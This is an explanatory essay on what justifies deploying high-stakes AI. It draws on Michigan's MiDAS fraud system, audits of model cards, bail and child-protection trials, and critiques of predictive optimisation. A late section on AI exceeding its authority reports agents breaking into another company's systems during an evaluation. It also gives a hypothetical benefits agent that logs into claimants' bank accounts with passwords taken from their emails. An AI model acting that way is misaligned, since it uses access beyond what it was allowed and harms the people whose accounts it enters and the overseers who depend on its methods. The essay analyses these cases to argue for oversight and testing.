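# Documentation, Demonstrated Performance and Human Oversight of High-Stakes AI

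## What it means to justify a high-stakes AI system

Governments, hospitals and armed forces use AI systems to help decide who receives benefits, which patients get treatment and what a weapon strikes. A system is high-stakes if its errors can seriously harm a person's life, health, liberty, livelihood or rights. Anyone who deploys such a system needs a justification, meaning a reason to believe its outputs are good enough to act on. People who work on AI governance disagree about what should count as a justification. Some argue that it should consist of a written record, performance measured for the specific use, and human oversight that someone has shown to work. Critics answer that this much proof is expensive and can keep useful systems from people who need them.

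### Michigan's fraud-detection system

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software searched for fraud among people who had drawn unemployment benefits, ruled on the cases it found and started collecting the money. The agency turned off the automatic fraud rulings in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the system had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people.

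In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the weeks for which a person had drawn benefits. Where an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the software assigned her $500 for every week, so she appeared to have hidden wages in eight weeks when she had earned nothing.

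MiDAS flagged that mismatch and sent a questionnaire to her online account or her last known address. If she did not answer within 10 days (14 for people who dealt with the agency by post), it recorded that she had deliberately deceived the agency. If she answered and ticked "I needed the money", it recorded the same finding, even if she also said she had not given false information on purpose. She then received a demand for repayment, with a penalty of two to four times the sum. If she did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

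Grant Bauserman appealed after Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. The agency intercepted his tax refund the next June, but in September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits all along and returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court recounted this history in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) and let him and another claimant sue the state for damages. Other claimants fared worse in federal court, where the Sixth Circuit granted two agency supervisors immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The judges noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money.

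*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 cases in which the agency had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that its computer system had made, and 44 percent of the other 22,589, which the system had opened and then referred to an investigator. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) puts the total at 43,928 reversals, which fits both percentages.

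The 85 percent figure is safer than the 93 percent that many accounts give, which comes from an earlier, partial review. In that review, the state cleared 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The district court repeated the 93 percent figure in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018), but only while reciting the plaintiffs' complaint.

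According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. The fraud findings were still errors, because Michigan law makes intent part of fraud and the software could not judge it.

The drop from 85 to 44 percent does not measure the value of putting a person in the process, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. The division between the two groups is also doubtful. The computer accounts for 64 percent of the reviewed cases in the August 2017 figures, but the district court recorded an agency estimate that only about 14.8 percent of determinations had potentially come from automatic rulings. Staff could also make fraud findings by following the same decision rules as the software.

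The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traced 72 percent of the reversals among cases that staff had handled to the practice of averaging wages over a quarter. Staff involvement had not prevented this bad assumption from affecting those cases.

### Four grounds for relying on a system

An agency in Michigan's position can have four different grounds for relying on its software, and traces of each appear in the MiDAS litigation.

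People often assume that a system works. The March 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes an agency unit that prepared files on bankrupt claimants so that the attorney general could oppose cancelling their debts. The unit had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which opens with a MiDAS case, argues that scholars and policymakers make the same assumption about AI in general.

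The maker's assurance is a stronger justification than this. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, assured the state that its product would comply with Michigan's employment security law and with federal rules. Such a promise matters in court, and this one helped keep FAST in the lawsuit. But it is very weak evidence of how many fraud findings would be correct, because FAST had coded the agency's decision rules and had its own reasons to express confidence in public.

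A written record of how a system was built and tested can reveal flaws in its design. MiDAS had plenty of documentation. The state's request for proposals required software able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", and an implementation specification allowed issues to be set up for automatic, system-led or staff-only decisions. Someone who read the decision rules could have spotted the worst flaw without running a test, because the rules treated an unanswered form as proof of intent, and silence is poor proof of intent. Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against those rules and that nobody heeded him. But no design document could have shown him how many of the people who left the form unanswered had lied.

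Only demonstrated performance answers that question, meaning results that are measured for the intended use, under conditions close to real use, and that others can check. Before sending any penalties, the agency could have had examiners investigate a sample of a few hundred flagged cases from scratch and compared their conclusions with the software's. It did something like this in 2016 and 2017, after the harm was done, and then owed more than $20.8 million in refunds. The state later agreed to pay claimants $20 million in a settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

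The condition that others can check the results is easy to overlook. The manager who led the MiDAS project testified that he and Geskey had looked into a complaint that the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and that they "did not find that to be the case". An outsider cannot check that answer without a description of the cases they examined and the standard they applied.

### Systems whose rules nobody wrote

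In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the district court wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency supplied and programmers coded. Most of what people now call AI is instead learned from data.

Developers train a program on examples when they don't know how to state the rule it should follow. An experienced radiologist, for instance, can recognise pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but she can't write down a rule for it in terms of the brightness of several million dots. To build a program that detects pneumonia, developers collect X-rays that radiologists have already labelled and start with a formula that contains a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure changes those values a little at a time until the formula's answers mostly agree with the labels. The developers write the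 training procedure and choose the examples, but the final values determine the rule, and nobody writes it.

This changes what evidence a justification can rely on. An auditor reading a logic tree can find the branch that treats an unanswered form as fraud. A learned system consists of millions or billions of numbers, with no such branch to find. The auditor also can't assume that the system will treat people unlike those in its training examples as sensibly as it treats the rest. Reading the design still tells her something, but the justification has to depend much more on testing than it would have in Michigan.

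### Verification, validation and intended use

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its written specification, from validation, which is checking whether it serves its intended use in the setting where it will operate.

MiDAS passes the first check and fails the second, at least if we take the agency's decision rules as the specification. The rules required the program to record fraud when no answer arrived in time, and it did. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director from 2014, testified that apart from occasional minor problems "it did what we thought it was to do". But the intended use was to identify people who had deliberately deceived the agency, and the reviewers later overturned every finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire.

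The specification arguably also included the law, since FAST had promised compliance with it. The U.S. Department of Labor found in November 2015 that the agency's practices violated federal law, in part because the agency inferred intent without any employee assessing it. If the law was part of the specification, MiDAS failed verification too. The result of verification therefore depends heavily on what the specification includes. An engineer who had only the logic trees to test against would have approved the software.

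Validation needs an equally definite statement of the intended use: the task, the users, the affected people and the operating conditions. The people affected by MiDAS included former claimants, because the software re-examined six years of past claims. Some of them had moved. Teddy Broe, the other claimant in the Michigan Supreme Court's case, missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped checking once his benefits ended. A trial on current claimants, who had to report to the agency every two weeks, would probably have made the questionnaire look like a reasonable way to reach people.

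### A person in, on or out of the loop

Human oversight means that a person monitors a system in use and can reject its output or stop it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) applies the term to the moment when an algorithm produces a particular decision, not to the earlier question of whether an agency should use the algorithm at all.

A person is in the loop when the system can't act until she approves each action. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised Michigan, suggested something close to this. MiDAS would have recommended decisions for examiners to review, although examiners would have needed a manager's approval only if they disagreed.

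A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. In Michigan, this might have been a supervisor who watched each night's rulings as they came through and had the authority to halt the run.

People are out of the loop when the system acts and nobody is in a position to step in. The file of Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, comes close to this. An employee opened three fraud cases against her. The screen that logged each stage then showed changes made within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., and marked "batch", which indicates an automatic step. An agency witness who reviewed the file still gave the opinion that an examiner had made the determinations.

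An employee's name on a file is weak evidence that a person exercised judgment. The plaintiffs first alleged that the agency hardly ever used human review, then dropped that claim and alleged instead that the review was cursory. An employee who must apply the software's own rules adds no judgment by signing. Even one who is free to disagree may go along with the software because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence to the contrary.

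### Counting the errors

A system's accuracy can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ widely. The invented numbers below describe a fraud detector that screens 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| System passes the claim | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

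The 490 honest claims that the system flags are false alarms, and the 20 fraudulent ones that it passes are missed cases. Sensitivity, the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, is 180 of 200, or 90 percent. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 180 of 670, or about 27 percent. A vendor could accurately advertise the 90 percent and a claimant's lawyer could accurately cite the 27 percent, but the positive predictive value is the figure that matters to a person who has just been accused.

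Positive predictive value also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent and that the system caught the same 90 percent of them while flagging the same 5 percent of honest claims. It would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 400 honest ones, so its positive predictive value would be 82 percent, even though the software had not changed. A positive predictive value that a vendor measured where fraud was common is therefore weak evidence of what the value would be where fraud is rare.

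Michigan's 85 percent reversal rate is a measure of this second kind. Among the cases that nobody had appealed, about 15 percent of the computer's fraud findings held up by the reviewers' standard. The sensitivity of MiDAS, meaning the share of real fraud it caught, remains unknown because the agency reviewed only cases in which it had already found fraud.

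## The argument against assuming that a system works

MiDAS was one system in one state, and a defender of automated decisions could put its failure down to bad management. Raji and colleagues think the case is typical. They do not number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. Deployed AI systems often fail at the task people use them for.
2. Scholars, journalists and policymakers nonetheless discuss AI as if it worked.
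3. Whether a system works comes before whether it is fair or explainable.
4. So anyone who deploys a system should first show that it works.

The conclusion is close to the paper's closing demand, that adequate assessment of functionality should be "a minimum requirement for mass deployment".

The second step can be true even though so much writing about AI is hostile, because hostile writers often take the technology's power for granted. The authors call this habit "criti-hype". They point to audits of hiring software, which mostly check that the software doesn't select one group at much lower rates than another, and rarely check whether it can pick good employees. They also cite a review of AI ethics guidelines, few of which mentioned that AI might not work as advertised. The exceptions they list include the draft of the EU's AI Act and American guidance on medical software.

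### Four ways to fail

The evidence comes from the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incident and Controversy Repository, a spreadsheet that journalism professionals helped to compile. The authors kept 283 of its more than 800 entries, all from 2012 to 2021, in which the failure of a technology presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven had caused the reported harm. They tagged each entry with a cause and merged the tags over several meetings into four classes, which they illustrated with well-known cases from the press and the academic literature.

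Some tasks are impossible. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to infer criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that a face could plausibly be linked to crime only through bias in whom society labels a criminal. If they are right, no amount of engineering could have achieved what the researchers claimed.

Engineering failures result from bad choices in building a system for a task that might have been done well. In 2015, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find foreign students in Britain who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable. The Home Office had nobody with the expertise to check these results but started cancelling visas anyway. Experts later put the error rate between 1 and 30 percent.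 If that means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, there were between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations.

Post-deployment failures appear only when a system meets conditions its developers did not prepare for. For example, Google used a large language model (a program trained on text to produce or interpret language) to help answer search queries. When someone asked what to do during a seizure, the search returned a list of things not to do because the model couldn't handle the word "not".

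The last class, communication failures, covers false or misleading claims about what a product can do. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition software at its default setting on members of the U.S. Congress, and the software falsely matched 28 of them to mugshots. Amazon answered that police should demand 95 or 99 percent confidence before accepting a match. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80 or 85 percent, and at least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

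### The remedies they propose

Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work is a familiar legal problem. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Warranty law lets a buyer recover roughly the price of goods that are unfit for their purpose. Discrimination suits are also easier when a hiring tool doesn't work, because an employer defending the tool has to show that it predicts something relevant to the job.

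Product liability was a weaker tool when the authors wrote, since no product liability suit over defective software had ever ended in a verdict. Courts doubted that software was a "product". Testing also cannot guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, so it is hard to decide how much testing is enough. The authors replied that a system that fails at its basic function is a much easier case than one with an obscure bug.

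The law has since moved in their direction. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses *Garcia*, a case about an AI chatbot in which the court refused to dismiss claims against the provider. The court based its reasoning on the product's design, including its lack of age checks. In the EU, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), strict liability covers AI products released on or after December 9, 2026, so victims need not prove negligence.

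Most of these remedies only take effect after someone has been hurt. They make it expensive to skip the test, which is weaker than requiring it. Those that could apply beforehand are internal audits modelled on those in aerospace, industry standards, and performance requirements that a buyer writes into a contract. The authors admit that self-regulation is far from adequate, because companies would be judging their own products.

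### Predicting a person's future

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a narrower and harsher argument against systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. These systems include COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, but not MiDAS, which judged past conduct using rules that people wrote.

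"Against Predictive Optimization" reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them. It picked eight with serious consequences, covering bail, child protection, hiring, university dropout, loans, suicide prevention, medical care and life insurance. It checked each system against seven objections and found at least partial evidence for the objection in all 56 cases. Partial evidence can come from a similar system or from the paper's own analysis.

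The most important objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be almost certain to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra tutoring won't keep her. The decision can also change the outcome being predicted, as when a high bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

Developers also have to predict something they can measure, which may be a poor stand-in for what they care about. ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, predicted health costs instead of health needs, but people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest. The data may also come from a different population than the people the system is used on. Some outcomes may be unpredictable even with more data. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, yet a simple model with two facts did about as well.

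The objection about fairness rests on a mathematical result. If two groups differ in how often the predicted event happens, a score that means the same thing in both groups can't also have the same false alarm rate in both. The invented fraud detector in the previous section shows the same conflict with error rates held fixed. Its positive predictive value rose from 27 to 82 percent when fraud became more common. If those figures came from two groups of claimants, most accusations would be wrong in the group with less fraud, while most would be right in the other.

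The remaining objections concern appeals and gaming. A real appeals process needs explanations and staff, and these use up the savings that persuaded people to adopt the system. People also adapt to whatever the system rewards. Under one proposal for allocating kidneys, patients whose kidneys failed earlier would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given patients a reason not to look after their kidneys.

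Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers who can't answer the objections should not go ahead. This goes further than their evidence, because finding a flaw in eight systems doesn't show that the flaw is large or that it outweighs the systems' benefits. In the abstract of their 2024 version, they claim only that these concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms", meaning by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers advertise.

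### What a collection of failures can prove

Dividing 283 by 800 does not show that about a third of AI systems fail. The repository's entries are there because something went wrong or caused controversy, and the authors selected the 283 because the technology had failed. A failure rate requires a count of all the systems in use, including the ones that work and attract no attention, and nobody has that count. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that people can collect accurate operating data and still be unable to use it to compare systems.

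Later writers have overlooked that a collection of reported failures can't support a claim about what most research shows. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, wrote in 2025 that most rigorous research shows AI systems failing "profoundly at even basic tasks" in many cases, and cited Raji and colleagues' collection as its source.

The word "often" in the first step is therefore unproven, but the argument doesn't need it. The collection shows that buyers have repeatedly put broken systems into use without noticing. The Home Office, for example, didn't notice because it had no way to tell a sound result from an unsound one. A buyer who can't tell the two apart without a test has good reason to test, even if most systems work.

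The claim that policy debate ignores the problem was fairer in 2022 than it is now. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant complained that developers do not clearly tell customers how capable and robust their models are, and another warned of severe harm from relying on under-tested systems. These are only individual comments, but neither participant assumes that AI works.

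### Whether function comes before fairness

Raji and colleagues have a good argument for the order they propose. Some fairness methods adjust an algorithm's scores but keep its ranking of people within each group, which is only worth doing if that ranking was right. Telling a rejected applicant how to improve her score is also pointless if the score doesn't predict anything.

This order is harder to follow in practice, though, because someone has to decide what counts as working. ImpactPro might have predicted costs very well, but whether it worked depends on whether its job was to predict costs or to find sick people. If its job was to find sick people, its failure to function and its unfairness to people with poor access to care are the same fault. A system can also be objectionable even if it works. Scanning social network users' posts for signs of suicide threatens their privacy however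 accurate the system is, and a regulator could reject it on that ground without testing it. So a system has to work for its use to be justified, but that doesn't always have to be checked first.

### Compared with the people who decide now

A system's error rate means little until we know the error rate of whoever would make the decision without it. Economists have studied this comparison most closely for bail. An American judge has to decide whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law requires the judge to base this decision on a prediction. In New York, the judge has to predict whether the defendant will come back to court.

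Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm to make that prediction for New York City. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the judges released defendants with a 75 percent risk at nearly the same rate as defendants with a 48 percent risk. In a simulation, releasing people by the algorithm's ranking reduced crime, here mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that the ranking could instead be used to cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime, though a city couldn't get both maximum gains at once.

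The researchers could see whether a released defendant returned to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. To estimate that, they used the fact that some judges are stricter than others and that defendants come before them more or less by chance. The people whom lenient judges release therefore provide some evidence about how the people whom strict judges jail would have behaved.

Another study, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the judges in their data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

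But in a randomised trial, a formula's recommendations did not make a judge's bail decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed about 1,900 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In roughly half, chosen at random, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

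The Wisconsin trial shows why an agency can't rely on someone else's comparison of humans and algorithms. Humans may be bad at a task, but that isn't evidence that a particular product is better at it. The trial doesn't directly contradict the New York results, since the Wisconsin formula was much simpler than the New York algorithm and the trial provides evidence mostly about one county's court.

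The best evidence for a predictive system comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which social workers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent among those children, although the workers investigated no more families overall. One of the tool's developers leads the research programme that includes the study, which is a reason for some caution, but Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the child protection agency did not control.

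This tool resembles the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, one of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues condemn, and it predicts a similar stand-in for maltreatment. So a system can have the flaws they list and still help children. But the workers did not simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers did better than the algorithm would have alone, perhaps because they considered which children an investigation would help. The critics had this difference between prediction and intervention in mind. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in a later working paper, whose provisional author list includes Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, along with two researchers from the Wisconsin study.

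Even where an algorithm is more accurate than a judge, that may not be enough to justify using it in the judge's place. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* raises the possibility that people regard an individual human judgment as morally better, or more legitimate, than a decision by rule. A defendant might reasonably want a judge to hear her even if the judge is somewhat more likely than an algorithm to be wrong.

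### What waiting costs

If the child protection tool works as well as the trial suggests, some children in every county that waits for more proof will suffer injuries that using the tool would have prevented. This is the most serious harm of demanding evidence first, and it is easy to miss because nobody can identify which children would have been safe.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) estimates that a better bail algorithm would prevent about 1,000 jail stays a year in New York City, assuming judges capture only a quarter of the simulated benefit. The average stay lasts 115 days at about $1,500 a day, of which the city would save about a fifth, or $34,500 per stay and $34.5 million a year. The paper measures value by dividing the benefit to the public by the net cost to the government. The savings exceed the cost of the software,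 so an infinite value here means only that the program pays for itself.

They found the same for algorithms in medicine, education and workplace inspections. But they only considered carefully built algorithms that fit policymakers' aims, so their examples are no more representative of the average product than the 283 failures are. Ludwig also runs the research centre that helped build New York's current tool. They want more money for developing and carefully evaluating such algorithms, and explicitly do not argue that governments should start using them widely.

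The disagreement about the burden of proof is therefore smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues presume that a predictive system is harmful until its developer shows otherwise, and Ludwig and colleagues presume that it is promising, but both want evidence before large-scale use. How much evidence is worth waiting for depends on a few quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an untested system is broken, *H* the harm a broken system does each month, *D* the number of months before anyone notices, *B* the monthly benefit of a working system and *T* the length of the test in months. Ignoring the price of the test, and assuming that it gives the right answer, testing first is better if

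*p* × *H* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *T*.

Suppose the harm and the benefit are equally large, the test takes six months, and a fault would go unnoticed for 22 months, about as long as MiDAS issued automatic fraud rulings. Then testing first is better if the chance of failure is above 21 percent. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold drops to about 8 percent. If the harm and benefit are equal but someone would notice the fault and stop the system within a month, the threshold rises to 86 percent. Below that, it makes more sense to start using the system and watch it closely.

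The burden of proof should therefore differ between uses. A wrongful fraud finding can go unnoticed for years, because the person it harms is poor and the agency has no reason to look. Wang and colleagues ask for more justification where the consequences are severe or where people can't go elsewhere. They also concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, is worse.

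The child protection trial suggests a way to reduce the conflict. The agency made the tool available for randomly chosen cases, so some families benefited while the researchers collected the evidence. Random assignment isn't possible for every system, and it would be a bad idea for one that might quickly do grave harm. The comparison should also include options other than better prediction. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) examines when a government would do more good by widening access to a service than by predicting more accurately who needs it. For bail, helping defendants get to court might be a cheap alternative.

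### Capable systems that exceed their authority

One passage by Raji and colleagues has aged badly. They called the fear that people could lose control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature", and thought it uncontroversial that such concerns were far from being realised. They reasoned that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first believe that it works at all. Four years later, in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were competent, whatever was wrong with them. A critic could fairly ask whether we can still learn much from a paper about products that don't work.

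Its forecast was wrong, and some of its examples are out of date. A current language model would probably not confuse what to do during a seizure with what not to do.

The reasoning behind the forecast was also faulty, because "works" can mean two things. A system can be capable, meaning it can do difficult things, or functional, meaning it does the job people use it for. Losing control of a system only requires that it be capable. Agents that attack an outside company during a test have failed at their job, but they could only attack it because they were good at breaking into computers. Raji and colleagues also wrote that worries about alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, assume that the industry can make its systems carry out any clearly stated objective. Many people who worry about alignment believe the industry can't reliably do this, and they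 see loss of control as a functionality failure with unusually bad consequences.

Much of the original argument still applies to more capable systems. A better model still can't find information about crime in a face that contains none, and a vendor can still exaggerate what its product does. Success at other tasks also doesn't show that a system is dependable in a benefits office. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the usual capability scores do not measure how likely a system is to perform correctly, and without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it. A change to the documents a system draws on, or an overly broad permission, can make an otherwise capable model unreliable.

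The deployer now has to show both that the system can do its task and that it does so by acceptable means. For example, a benefits office might test two AI agents for checking claims. The first wrongly rejects a third of valid claims, so it can't do its task. The second decides almost every claim correctly, but does so by logging in to claimants' bank accounts with passwords it found in their emails. If the office only counts correct decisions, the second agent looks excellent, possibly because of the break-ins.

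A more capable model would probably fix the first agent but could make the second one worse, since a better agent can find more ways around a restriction. The office would need to examine the actions the agent took to reach each decision, and to include test cases in which breaking a rule would make the task easier. It should also withhold access the agent doesn't need, because even a long run of good behaviour in tests can't guarantee that the agent will never misuse it.

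## Documentation: what a written record can and cannot establish

A benefits office can say that it examined every action its AI agents took, but nobody outside the office can check this unless the office kept a record. A record alone can settle some questions, such as which version of a system was running on a given day. On others, such as whether the system works, a record is only as reliable as the tests it describes.

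### The main kinds of record

A datasheet describes the data a system learned from. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers list each component's properties and operating limits. The people who assembled the data answer questions about why they collected it, what each entry represents, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses it suits. The datasheet for a pneumonia detector's training data might show that every X-ray came from adults at one hospital. A children's hospital would then know to be wary, but it would have to test the detector to find out how many children it would misdiagnose.

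A model card is a short document that describes a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card gives the model's intended uses, the uses its developers advise against, the data they tested it on and the results, broken down by groups of people where that matters. But a hospital buys a product that includes more than the model, and the card may leave out the threshold at which the product raises an alert or what the nurse sees on the screen.

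Developers of large general-purpose models publish system cards with their major releases. A system card covers the model and its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and reports which risks the developer looked for and what it found. Since these models have no single intended use, a system card can't show that a model is fit for a particular one, such as work in a benefits office. It also covers only the failures the developer thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Even an honest system card based on those evaluations would have omitted these failures. The company paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

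An operating log records the time, input, output and version each time people use a system, and what a person then did with the result. It can be evidence of what happened in one person's case, as the log of Kristen Mendyk's file was in Michigan. Logs are less useful if someone can edit them afterwards. In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI recommended keeping its agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

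Version records help people trace a fault. MeriTalk, an outlet that covers government technology, reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since September 8, 2026 requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. If one of those models later turns out to be faulty, the department can find the software it was used to generate or test.

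The technical file is the most demanding of these records. Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to draw up the file before the system goes on the market and to keep it current. Annex IV lists the required contents, including the system's intended purpose, design, training data, human oversight measures, accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable ways of causing harm, and a plan for monitoring it after sale. The file must also contain test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Article 12 separately requires the system to be able to log events automatically.

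The provider keeps the file to show an authority that it has met the law's requirements. The public generally can't read it. The file must describe the specific product, so a company can't submit a description of its general approach to risk instead. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, warns that the file will be harder to compile if the provider waits until development is over.

Many providers will also lack some of the information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build hiring software on another developer's general-purpose model. Such a company is responsible for the whole system's compliance, but the model's developer knows what went into the model and may keep it secret. The software company can still test the finished system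 on job applications, but it can't report facts about the training data that the developer hasn't shared.

### A vague entry and a checkable one

The table below shows two versions of part of a model card for a fictional triage tool that suggests to nurses which emergency patients need a doctor immediately. Both versions describe the same tool and test.

| | Vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Supports clinicians in emergency settings | Suggests to the triage nurse whether an adult who walks into an emergency department should see a doctor within 10 minutes |
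| Not for | Not a substitute for clinical judgment | Children, pregnant patients and people who arrive by ambulance, because we did not test it on them |
| Test data | A large and diverse set of real patients | All 12,000 adult walk-in visits to Hospitals A and B from January to June 2026, none of them used in training; two senior doctors, who did not see the tool's output, judged 600 to be urgent |
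| Results | 90 percent accurate | Version 2.1 flagged 540 of the 600 urgent patients (90 percent) and 1,140 of the 11,400 others (10 percent) |
| Known weaknesses | Performance may vary between populations | Flagged only 84 of the 120 urgent patients over 80 (70 percent) |

Every entry in the vague column is true. The tool was right about 10,800 of 12,000 patients, so it was 90 percent accurate. But only 600 of the patients were urgent, so a tool that never flagged anyone would have been 95 percent accurate. A reader can work this out from the checkable column, which also shows that the tool caught 95 percent of urgent patients aged 80 or under and 70 percent of those over 80, a difference that matters to a hospital with many elderly patients.

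No result could contradict the statement "Performance may vary between populations", but an auditor with access to the two hospitals' records could find out whether the entry about patients over 80 is wrong. She would need that access because the developer could have invented precise numbers as easily as vague ones.

### What audits of documentation have found

In the largest audit of model cards, *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by October 2022. They found cards for 32,111 of them, or about 43 percent (the paper prints 44.2 percent, which doesn't match its own counts). Models with cards made up 90.5 percent of downloads, so few people used most of the undocumented models.

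They then searched the cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in. Developers explained how they had built a model much more often than how well it worked. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, 17 percent had one on limitations and 15 percent had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent covered limitations and 47 percent covered evaluation. Across all cards, only 27 percent of the evaluation sections contained sentences about results, so only about 4 percent of cards reported any. The true figure is probably higher, since the method classified sentences and may have missed tables of scores.

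Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the team compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately, although nobody had improved the models themselves. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, so a developer who already has the information can't really claim that writing one takes too long. If a card attracts users regardless of the model's quality, a developer has a commercial reason to write one but no particular reason to fill in the sections that might put users off.

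*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a later and much smaller audit, gives a better impression. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, more than 90 percent included evaluation metrics and roughly 60 percent listed uses that the developers advised against. The two audits chose and scored their cards differently, so the gap between 15 and 90 percent doesn't measure progress.

Since 2023, researchers have published a yearly index of how much large developers disclose about their foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

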